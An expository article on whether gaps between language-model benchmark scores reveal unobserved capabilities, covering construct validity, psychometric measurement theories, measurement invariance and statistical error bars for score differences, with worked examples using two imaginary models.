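# Using benchmark score differences to discover unobserved capabilities in language models

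## What a gap between benchmark scores is and what is inferred from it

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. People now use such models to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

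Different benchmarks rarely rank models the same way. A model can be near the top in mathematics but average at reading charts, and two models can swap places from one benchmark to the next. People often attribute such a difference to an ability that none of the scores measures directly, such as planning. Sometimes they are right, but the difference can also come from a lucky run of questions or the form in which the model has to answer. Researchers disagree about how much a difference in scores can establish on its own.

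### Two models and two tests

Two imaginary models, P and Q, are tested on two imaginary benchmarks of 200 items each. One benchmark has arithmetic word problems like those in school textbooks. The other has scheduling puzzles, in which the model must fit meetings into a timetable while satisfying every condition on a list.

| | Arithmetic word problems | Scheduling puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% (160 of 200) | 74% (148 of 200) |
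| Model Q | 71% (142 of 200) | 79% (158 of 200) |

A score gap is a difference between two scores, and there are three ways to get one:

- Compare one model on two tasks. P does 6 points better on word problems than on scheduling.
- Compare two models on one task. P leads Q by 9 points on word problems and trails by 5 on scheduling.
- Test one model in two ways on the same task. Give P the 200 scheduling puzzles again, this time with room to write out its working before it answers, and see whether the 74% moves.

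*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on questions in their original wording with the share of questions the same models got right in at least one paraphrase. The second figure was substantially higher. Part of that difference is expected, since several attempts at a question give a model more chances to get it right by luck.

People are most tempted to infer separate abilities from a swap like the one between P and Q, but swaps are common. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order). If scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size implies that nearly a quarter of all pairs of models change order between them.

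### Performance and the ability behind it

P's score on 200 scheduling puzzles describes how it performed on one occasion. To say that P can schedule is to make a claim about its capability, or ability, which is what it can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report scores as if they were abilities. Inferring an ability from a score requires construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure.

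Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what shows on a given occasion. Someone can perform badly despite having the competence, or perform well without it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he will make mistakes, though he has lost none of his skill. If he had no such skill, he could still get every vase right because he had seen these same vases before with their labels on, or because he was sorting them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

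Having an ability is harder to define than it looks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it by an average. Let m(q, p) be the model's result on question q with prompt p (the text that puts the question to the model). The model has the ability if the expected value of m(q, p), taken over many questions and many prompts, is significantly above some baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. Harding and Sharadin require only that some set of conditions exists in which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. A model that solves scheduling puzzles reliably with one unusual prompt, but fails with all the others, would have the ability under Harding and Sharadin's definition but could easily lack it under the averaging one.

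The rule for counting a question as solved can decide which of two models looks better. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models on several equivalent wordings of each question. In about half of the pairs of models with nearly equal average success, the better-looking model changed depending on whether a model had to succeed on at least one of five wordings or on all five.

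### Three things people mean by an unobserved capability

An unobserved capability is an ability that no reported score shows directly. People use the idea in three quite different situations.

In one of them, an observer infers an ability as the common cause of several scores. For example, a model does well on timetables, seating plans and delivery routes, and the observer supposes that a single ability to satisfy several constraints at once explains all three results. No score measures this ability directly, so its name refers to whatever makes the scores go up together.

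In other cases, the model has the ability but the test did not bring it out. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. One was to ask a model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. The probabilities often identified the grammatical sentence more reliably than the answers did. Judging sentences on request is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even if it tracks subject-verb agreement well.

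There are also abilities that nobody has tested. Harding and Sharadin think most abilities of interest are untested, because benchmarks take a lot of work to build. One of their examples is organising a particular user's calendar. An evaluator who wanted to know whether Q could do that would probably guess from its 79% score on scheduling puzzles. Q may lack the ability, in which case more inventive prompting will not produce it.

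People can draw different inferences from the same gap. If model Q outscores model P on scheduling puzzles, they might infer that Q's score comes from an ability to handle several constraints at once, that P has an ability the puzzles failed to bring out, or that Q would be better at managing someone's calendar. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

### What else could produce the gap

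More ordinary explanations should be ruled out before Q is credited with a special ability. These are the main possible explanations for the scores of P and Q, with the two that involve real abilities last.

- Chance may account for some of it. On a fresh draw of 200 items each score could easily move by a few points.
- The tests may differ in difficulty. If word problems are simply easier, that would explain P's 6 points. It would not explain the swap, because Q does better on the supposedly harder test.
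- The answer format may suit one model. Perhaps the puzzles are multiple choice, the word problems require a typed number, and Q is good at choosing among options. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found cases where benchmarks with the same design ranked the models more alike than benchmarks on the same concept did.
- P may have met the word problems, answers included, in its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who were studying causal reasoning when they found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.
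- The difference may lie in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, sampling or training that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. A prompt that works well for Q may work badly for P.
- Both tests may draw on one ability to different degrees. That would make a lead grow or shrink from one test to the other. It cannot by itself turn a lead into a deficit, provided that having more of the ability never hurts.
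- The tests may draw on two separate abilities, with P stronger in one and Q in the other.

Several explanations for a gap can be true at once, which makes them hard to separate. A change in elicitation alone has overturned a published comparison. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues found people better than language models at following subject-verb agreement through deeply nested clauses. That study had given the people instructions, training and feedback without giving the models any of these. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

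Two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same gap in scores on analogy puzzles. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on several kinds of these puzzles, including some that require applying a change in one string of letters to another string. Lewis and Mitchell then found that scores on the letter puzzles fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did unreliably without a tool, and attributed the drop to poor counting. Both explanations predict the drop, and its size doesn't favour either one.

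The reason can be put algebraically. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a model's result on an item roughly as

φ = θ + s + r + g + ε

Here φ is the observed result and θ the model's underlying level on that item. The next three terms are systematic shifts: s comes from the wording, r from settings such as how much randomness the sampling allows, and g from context such as standing instructions. Random error is ε. Average over the items, subtract one score from another, and the gap is

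Δφ = Δθ + Δs + Δr + Δg + Δε

which leaves one known number on the left and five unknown ones on the right. Using identical settings for both models does not necessarily remove Δr, because the same setting can help one model and hurt the other. Even Δθ is not purely a matter of ability when the two scores come from different tests, since an easier test raises θ for everybody.

### Evidence, or only a lead

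Inference to the best explanation means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in 1965 that one must be able to reject the alternatives before drawing this conclusion (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*).

Everyone in the debate can accept that much. They part over whether scores already collected can ever do the rejecting.

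On one view, score differences can be evidence of unobserved capabilities if there are enough of them. Jo and Wilson stress that even a plain score involves an inference, since we observe 160 right answers and conclude that a model can do arithmetic. Psychologists infer traits from many imperfect questions in the same way, and Kearns argues for treating language models similarly. Every mathematics benchmark has faults, but an estimate that pools many of them should be better than any one alone. If P led Q on ten tests that needed calculation and trailed on ten that needed keeping track of several constraints, and the tests in each group differed in format, source and prompt, a leaked answer key might explain one of those results but would be a poor explanation of all twenty. On this view, anyone who takes P's 80% score as evidence that it can do arithmetic would be inconsistent to refuse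 to count such a pattern as evidence.

Pooling cancels only the faults that differ from test to test, not those the tests share. Kearns, who is sympathetic to the project, finds that the abilities extracted by existing statistical methods are often proxies for model size.

On the other view, a pattern of gaps only suggests a hypothesis, which still has to be tested on new material. The observer usually names the ability after seeing the scores, so the name can be expected to fit them. Harding and Sharadin grant that behaviour is always consistent with more than one explanation, and they propose interventions to distinguish between the explanations. The model's answer should change only when something relevant to the task changes. To test Q, an experimenter might alter one condition in a puzzle so that a different timetable becomes correct, and separately rename all the meetings. If Q is scheduling,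 only the first change should alter its timetable.

Philosophers have used the word "abduction" for both activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes its modern sense, in which explanatory reasoning justifies a hypothesis, from Charles Sanders Peirce's older sense, which concerns how people come up with hypotheses. Douven (2025) notes in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce's writings on the subject never mention a best explanation. People who treat gaps as leads are doing abduction in Peirce's sense, and they suspect their opponents of mistaking it for the modern kind.

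A new test also yields a score, which is open to the same rival explanations as the old scores. Its advantage is that somebody can predict the result before seeing it, and the prediction can fail. A large and varied table of old scores can provide some of this advantage too, if the observer forms the hypothesis on half the table and checks it on the rest.

Both attitudes can appear in the same work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* starts from the finding that a single dimension captures about half the variation in a large table of benchmark scores. One deep ability might drive all the scores, or developers might be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, and the scores would look much the same either way. The post treats a smaller second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, as slight evidence for many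 separate abilities. It then proposes a real test, which is to build a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained on and see whether its scores follow the main dimension. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot easily say what would be unusual for them.

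## What a benchmark score measures

A gap between scores on two benchmarks is informative about abilities only if it is clear what each benchmark measures, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to that. Psychologists use the term "construct" for the theoretical quantity a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or extraversion. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so test designers pick tasks that seem to depend on it and hope that the scores reflect it.

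A benchmark can fail to measure its construct, the ability it is meant to test, in two main ways. The tasks may leave out part of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. They may also reward something outside the construct, such as neat formatting in a test of mathematics. The resulting differences in scores are called construct-irrelevant variance.

### Three benchmarks with one label

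Suppose model P from the earlier example takes three more imaginary benchmarks, all with the label "mathematical reasoning".

- Benchmark A consists of competition problems written for students without calculators. P scores 85%.
- Benchmark B has the same problems with long, awkward numbers in place of the original ones. P scores 68%.
- Benchmark C has the problems of A unchanged, but P must give each answer in a strict machine-readable format. P scores 74%.

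The 17-point gap between A and B arises because A leaves out arithmetic with larger numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, describes this problem. Writers of calculator-free exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on those exams would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The 11-point gap between A and C comes from C's scoring program, which rejected some of P's correct answers because of a misplaced bracket.

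Whether A is the faulty test in the first comparison depends on the definition of mathematical reasoning. Calculation may not be part of it, since plenty of good mathematicians are bad at long multiplication. If it isn't, A is fine and B rewards an irrelevant skill. The scores are the same under either definition, so the designer has to decide what the label covers, preferably before seeing any results.

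Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the unwanted skill separately. An evaluator could test P on formatting alone, or let it retry when an answer is in the wrong format. If P's score on C then rises to 85%, formatting caused the whole gap.

### Checking a test against other tests

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate across many test-takers with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs. Correlation ignores the average level, so if every model scores exactly 17 points lower on B than on A, the two benchmarks correlate perfectly and B is just harder. Evidence against convergent validity would be models ranking differently on the two benchmarks. P's gap is therefore not evidence against either benchmark without the other models' scores.

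It is easy to forget to check discriminant validity, which is whether a test correlates less with tests of other concepts than with tests of the same concept. A correlation of 0.8 between two reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure reasoning if a vocabulary quiz also correlates with both at 0.8. Desai and colleagues found failures of this kind, in which a shared design mattered more than a shared concept.

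One common check of whether two scales measure different things divides the average correlation between questions from different scales by the average correlation between questions from the same scale. If questions about energy at work correlate with questions about pride in work at 0.45, and questions within each scale correlate at 0.50, the ratio is 0.9 and the two scales barely measure different things. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, treats two scales as indistinguishable when the ratio is above 0.85. Across 37 models, an average of 67% of the pairs of scales failed, about twice the rate in the human data, where 4 of 12 pairs failed.

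The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a consensus guideline for test developers, call for evidence that a test's questions measure something in common before anyone treats the total score as a meaningful summary. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this to language models. A question is suspect if the models that do well on the rest of the benchmark do no better on it than other models, or do worse. The answer key may be wrong, or the answer may have leaked. Finding such questions requires results for each question, which leaderboards do not consistently publish.

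A benchmark can pass all these checks and still fail to predict what a model does outside the test. This is a concern for benchmarks that use medical licensing questions. A good exam result helps predict a human candidate's work on a ward partly because candidates have spent years on wards. A model lacks that experience, so researchers have to measure how well its exam score predicts its handling of real patient records.

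*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the questions and prompts, but they did not align with the models' behaviour, and in some cases the correlation was negative. Exam scores may well predict behaviour better than these tests of attitudes do, but the result shows that a score can be stable without being valid.

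### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers address these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the abstracts and left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

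| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the thing to be measured | 78.2% |
| Items taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Some items taken from readily available datasets | a further 27.0% |
| Structured answers, such as JSON, for at least some items | 21.1% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
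| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts whose meaning people dispute. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, so readers of the rest had no way to begin checking convergent validity.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts only what the articles reported, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks worked. A benchmark may be good even if its article presents no evidence of validity, but the article then gives readers no reason to believe that it is. When two such benchmarks are compared, this problem affects both scores.

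### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers have given three main accounts of what it means to say that P's score measures reasoning, assuming the designer has done every check. A score gap can prove something different under each account.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct is defined by its place in a nomological network, a web of predicted relations among constructs and observable results. On this account, reasoning is whatever relates to sequence puzzles, working memory and the rest of the network as the theory predicts. A gap between scores supports the theory if the theory predicted it. For example, if the theory holds that scheduling relies on working memory more than arithmetic does, then models with poor working memory should trail other models by more on scheduling puzzles than on arithmetic. An unpredicted gap is mainly a reason to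 revise the network or distrust one of the tests.

Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane asked whether argument and evidence justify a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use, rather than judging the test itself. The same score difference can justify one conclusion but not another. Model Q's 5-point lead on scheduling puzzles might be reason enough to have Q make the timetables for an office whose timetables resemble the puzzles. Concluding that Q is better at planning would take a much longer argument, with support for every step.

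Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the hardest to satisfy. It holds that a test measures a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Q's lead would establish a superior planning ability only if Q had that ability and it caused the lead. Even many correlations might not show this, because something else could have caused them all.

People who talk about hidden abilities usually seem to mean that something in the model causes its scores, which is Borsboom's view. They often support this with a pattern of correlations, the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

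*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, combines the two. It draws the network as a diagram in which constructs cause scores, then checks whether the observed relations fit the diagram. This makes the causal assumptions easier to see, although a different diagram could fit equally well.

### The case for networks

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He objects to Borsboom's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble reasoning.

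A defender of Borsboom could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a trained model produce its behaviour. Freiesleben thinks the findings so far are too narrow, since most concern things like the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. If the defender instead identifies an ability with the behaviour itself, the causal claim fails, because a model's success on one kind of task does not cause its success on another. Freiesleben also rejects giving up talk of abilities in models, because people find such talk useful for predicting what models will do.

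He objects that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in working out what reasoning is. One could argue at length about which conclusions a reasoning score supports while leaving "reasoning" vague.

Freiesleben proposes designing the network before building any benchmark. He would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which arranges abilities in three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle. These correlate with one another, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations. Freiesleben admits that reasoning in language models may have a different place in the structure, but he would still start with the human theory because people who hear that a model can reason will assume the human meaning.

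Borsboom objects that networks give a term a meaning without picking out anything in the world, because few psychological terms have relations so distinctive that only one thing could fit them. Freiesleben replies that the networks in psychology have been too simple. An evaluator can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists have difficulty putting the same volunteers through dozens of tests.

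More tests may not remove the confusion between ability and model size that Kearns found, though. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so a variable that measured only size would correlate positively with memory, sequences and syllogisms, just as a network for reasoning predicts. Adding more benchmarks on which large models do well would not resolve the ambiguity. The network needs predictions that differ from those based on size alone, for instance that further training on facts will improve a model's quiz scores without changing its scores on syllogisms.

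A defender of Kane could instead reply that many uses of benchmarks need no network. Kane distinguishes theoretical constructs from observable attributes, and accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically require a network. A firm that wants to know how often Q will produce a workable timetable is asking about an observable attribute. It needs reason to think the test puzzles resemble its own timetables, and a theory of planning would be of little use to it. Freiesleben concedes part of this, since he expects his account to borrow from Kane's once people turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

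Borsboom's objection matters more for hidden abilities, because a person inferring one wants to know what caused the scores. A network can fit very well without showing which of several possible causes produced them.

### The same answers under different theories

After evaluators settle on the construct, they still have to decide how to estimate ability from a model's answers. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators make this decision whenever they report a score, usually without noticing. Jo and Wilson describe five theories of capability borrowed from human testing and report that results can depend strongly on which one the evaluator assumes.

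Most benchmarks follow classical test theory, which in practice means averaging over the questions and counting each of them equally. Item response theory lets questions differ. It gives the probability of a correct answer to question i as

P(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, and aᵢ describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

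A hypothetical test has four puzzles, all with b = 0. Two are sharp (a = 2) and two are blunt (a = 0.5). P solves only the sharp ones and Q solves only the blunt ones. Both score 50%, so classical test theory finds no gap between them. Under item response theory, the θ that makes the observed answers most likely is about +0.86 for P and −0.86 for Q. These values would give P an 85% chance of solving another sharp puzzle and Q a 15% chance. Four puzzles are far too few for reliable estimates, but the disagreement comes from the theories, so a longer test would not necessarily remove it.

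Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. They allow for slips, when someone with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and for lucky guesses. The evaluator must decide how the skills combine. For example, a scheduling puzzle might require both keeping track of the conditions and searching through possible timetables, or either skill might be enough because there are two ways to solve it.

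This choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that half of all models have each skill, independently of the other, and that slips and lucky guesses each happen one time in ten. After a model solves one puzzle, the probability that it has both skills is 75% if the puzzle requires both, but 32% if either is enough.

An evaluator can sometimes tell which of these assumptions is right, but only with more data than a single score gap on the scheduling puzzles. They could write some items that need only tracking and others that need only searching, then look at models that pass one group and fail the other. These models should fail the scheduling puzzles if both skills are necessary and solve them if one is enough.

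One of Jo and Wilson's remaining two theories arranges skills in a graph of prerequisites, so that evidence about addition also changes the estimate for algebra. The other uses response times, which reflect effort and fluency in people. A model's delay may have more to do with a busy server, so Jo and Wilson suggest instead measuring how much computation the model allocates.

All the theories must account for the shifts that wording causes. Jo and Wilson assume that these average out to zero over all the natural phrasings of a question. But a benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each question, so if the designer's style happens to suit P, the resulting gain in P's score is treated as ability.

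### Giving human tests to language models

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people, and researchers also give models personality questionnaires. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects that test developers calibrated these tests on people, not language models. A model's score may therefore not mean what the same score would mean for a person.

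Psychologists have a name for the property at stake. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in two groups. To see what this requires, write a test-taker's score on item i as

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is a factor, an unmeasured variable that a statistical model introduces to explain why scores rise and fall together. The loading λᵢ is the number that says how strongly the item depends on the factor. The intercept τᵢ is the expected score when the factor is zero, and εᵢ is random error. *Plausible but Not Valid* sets out the usual three steps for testing invariance:

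- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too.

Comparing average scores requires all three. If the groups have equal loadings but different intercepts, the average gap on an item is

Δxᵢ = Δτᵢ + λᵢΔξ

and part of it has nothing to do with the construct. Two groups with identical ability would still show a gap of Δτᵢ.

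Researchers have found failures at the earlier steps. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared how people and three language models answered two established personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the models might not have these constructs at all.

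*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested metric invariance with models that imitated particular people on a 44-item personality inventory. The researchers varied what they told the models about each person. When the models had demographic details, all the psychological measures and results from experiments on biases, 29 of the 44 items had different loadings in the human and model data. In two other versions, 32 items did.

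If a study doesn't find the human structure in language models, the models may have no stable traits, their traits may be organised differently, or the method of questioning may be at fault. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, reports that models' questionnaire answers often bear little resemblance to the human structure. It also describes work by Ye and colleagues, who analysed values in text that models wrote freely and largely recovered the structure that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had proposed for people.

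*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a questionnaire written specifically for models. The researchers extracted five factors from half of the repeated runs and used the other half to check them. They still found a gap between how the models described themselves and how human raters judged their behaviour. This suggests that a model's answers can form clear factors without accurately describing the model.

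Personality items have no right answers, so none of this shows that ability tests fail in the same way. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, studied two tests that do have right answers: a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times.

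On the chemistry test, the students and the chatbots had similar average scores, about 71% and 76%, but their scores on individual questions were very different. On question 17 the students scored 48% and the chatbots 98%, while on question 22 the students scored 66% and the chatbots 24%.

Differential item functioning, the method in the title, checks whether test-takers from two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of answering a given question correctly. One version of the method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Some of these favoured the chatbots and others the humans, so a small gap in overall scores can hide large differences on individual questions. To estimate how often the method flags questions falsely, the researchers ran it with random samples of people in place of the chatbots.

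These results are good evidence that equal total scores need not mean equal abilities, but they don't show which ability differs. Both tests included figures and images, so a question might have been hard for a chatbot because of the chemistry or because of the picture. Matching people and chatbots on the rest of the test is also somewhat circular, because the match is fair only if the remaining questions measure the same thing in both groups. That is doubtful when ten of the 22 questions are suspect.

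Comparisons between two language models need measurement invariance as well. When P and Q take the same benchmark, P may solve the problems by calculation and Q by recognising familiar ones, and we can't tell this from a single score for each model. Testing for invariance requires many test-takers in each group being compared. Running one model many times is a doubtful substitute, because twenty runs of P differ mainly through random sampling, whereas twenty students differ in what they know.

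## Whether a gap is larger than noise and survives a change of scale

Suppose that both benchmarks measure exactly what their designers intended. P and Q would still have scored a little differently on another 200 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, so a score is an estimate of what the model would get on the whole supply. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure. For a model that gets a share s of n items right, it is

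SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

P's 80% on word problems has a standard error of 2.8 points, and its 74% on scheduling has one of 3.1.

The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce such a gap only 5% of the time. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so a gap is significant if its interval excludes zero.

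| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| P on word problems, minus P on scheduling | 6 | 4.2 | −2.2 to 14.2 |
| P minus Q on word problems | 9 | 4.3 | 0.6 to 17.4 |
| Q minus P on scheduling | 5 | 4.2 | −3.3 to 13.3 |
| P's gap between the tests, minus Q's | 14 | 6.0 | 2.2 to 25.8 |

P scores 6 points higher on word problems than on scheduling, a gap that could easily be luck. Q scores 8 points lower, so the two models' gaps differ by 14 points, as the last row shows. That difference is significant, so P's standing relative to Q probably depends on the test.

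These scores don't establish the reversal, though. It requires P to be better at word problems and Q to be better at scheduling, and Q's lead on scheduling is only 1.2 standard errors. If the two models were equally good at scheduling, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time. P may be better at word problems and no worse than Q at scheduling.

Miller gives a similar example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark and trails by 3.1 on a programming benchmark and 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant, although it is the smallest of the three differences. The mathematics benchmark has 5,000 questions, while the programming one has 164. The multilingual benchmark has 2,500, but these are the same 250 questions in ten languages.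 A model that can solve a problem in French can probably solve it in German, so the translations add less information than new questions would.

Items grouped in this way provide less information than the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller's standard error for a real model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping.

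### Models that answer the same items

The calculation for P and Q treated their scores as independent. If they answered the same 200 puzzles, this is too pessimistic, because puzzles that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √(SE_P² + SE_Q² − 2r·SE_P·SE_Q)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. With r = 0.5, the standard error of Q's lead on scheduling falls from 4.2 points to 3.0.

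Only the puzzles that one model solved and the other missed are evidence of a difference between them. Suppose Q solved every puzzle that P solved and ten more. Its 5-point lead would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and would be hard to attribute to luck. Now suppose Q solved 35 puzzles that P missed, and P solved 25 that Q missed. The lead is still 5 points, but the standard error is 3.9. Both cases can produce the same two totals, so the totals alone don't show which one occurred.

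Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models item by item. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. For P and Q that would be roughly 3 points, so Q's lead would still not be statistically significant. Pairing helps more with the 14-point difference of differences, reducing its standard error to about 4.3. It doesn't help with P's own 6-point gap, because the word problems and scheduling puzzles have no items in common to pair.

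A language model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers to each question can make a test much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

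Repeated runs on the same problems don't measure data noise. P could score exactly 80% on every run even if the 200 problems happened to be easier for it than most. So an error bar based only on the spread between runs is too narrow for a claim about ability.

Many benchmarks have too few questions to distinguish the score gaps people draw conclusions from and noise. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions, even if the answers themselves involve no randomness.

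Scores from an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, contain an error that adding questions does not remove. A different judge or a differently worded grading instruction can shift all the results together. In two applications, Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than they should have been. The problem worsens with more data, because the reported error keeps shrinking while the error from the choice of judge and instruction stays the same size.

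### Searching through many gaps

Twenty benchmarks form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and each pair can be tested for a change in P's advantage over Q. If the advantage were the same on all twenty, tests at the 5% level would flag about 9 or 10 pairs by chance. These false alarms tend to come in groups because each benchmark belongs to 19 pairs. One lucky score for P could produce half a dozen that look like independent evidence.

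The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 190 comparisons, a gap must be about 3.65 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The 14-point difference between P and Q is 2.3 standard errors, or 3.3 with pairing. It would pass if somebody had predicted it for these two benchmarks in particular, but not if somebody had found it by searching through twenty. The search requires a stricter threshold, even though the scores are the same, because the searcher had 189 other chances to find a large gap.

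Corrections of this kind require a lot more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the Bonferroni correction to 40 leaderboard comparisons and found that each then needed about 2.1 times as many items. None of the gaps of 2 points or less could be distinguished from chance, with or without the correction. Among ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, four were unresolved before the correction and six after it. Nearly all gaps above 5 points could still be distinguished from chance.

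In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), several standard corrections kept false alarms well below 5% but typically detected a true difference only about a fifth of the time. The simulated samples ranged from 15 to 1,000 items, and many were small. Finding no significant gaps with these corrections is therefore weak evidence that the models have the same profile of abilities.

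A gap picked because it was the largest in the table is also likely to be an overestimate, because luck helps make a gap the largest and that luck won't recur on new items.

### The reliability of a difference

People often want to compare gaps across many models, for instance to say that P is unusually weak at scheduling for a model so good at arithmetic. That requires the gaps to be reliable. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between test-takers that is not random error. If two tests have equal variance and independent errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

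r_D = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy)/(1 − r_xy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests and r_xy is the correlation between them.

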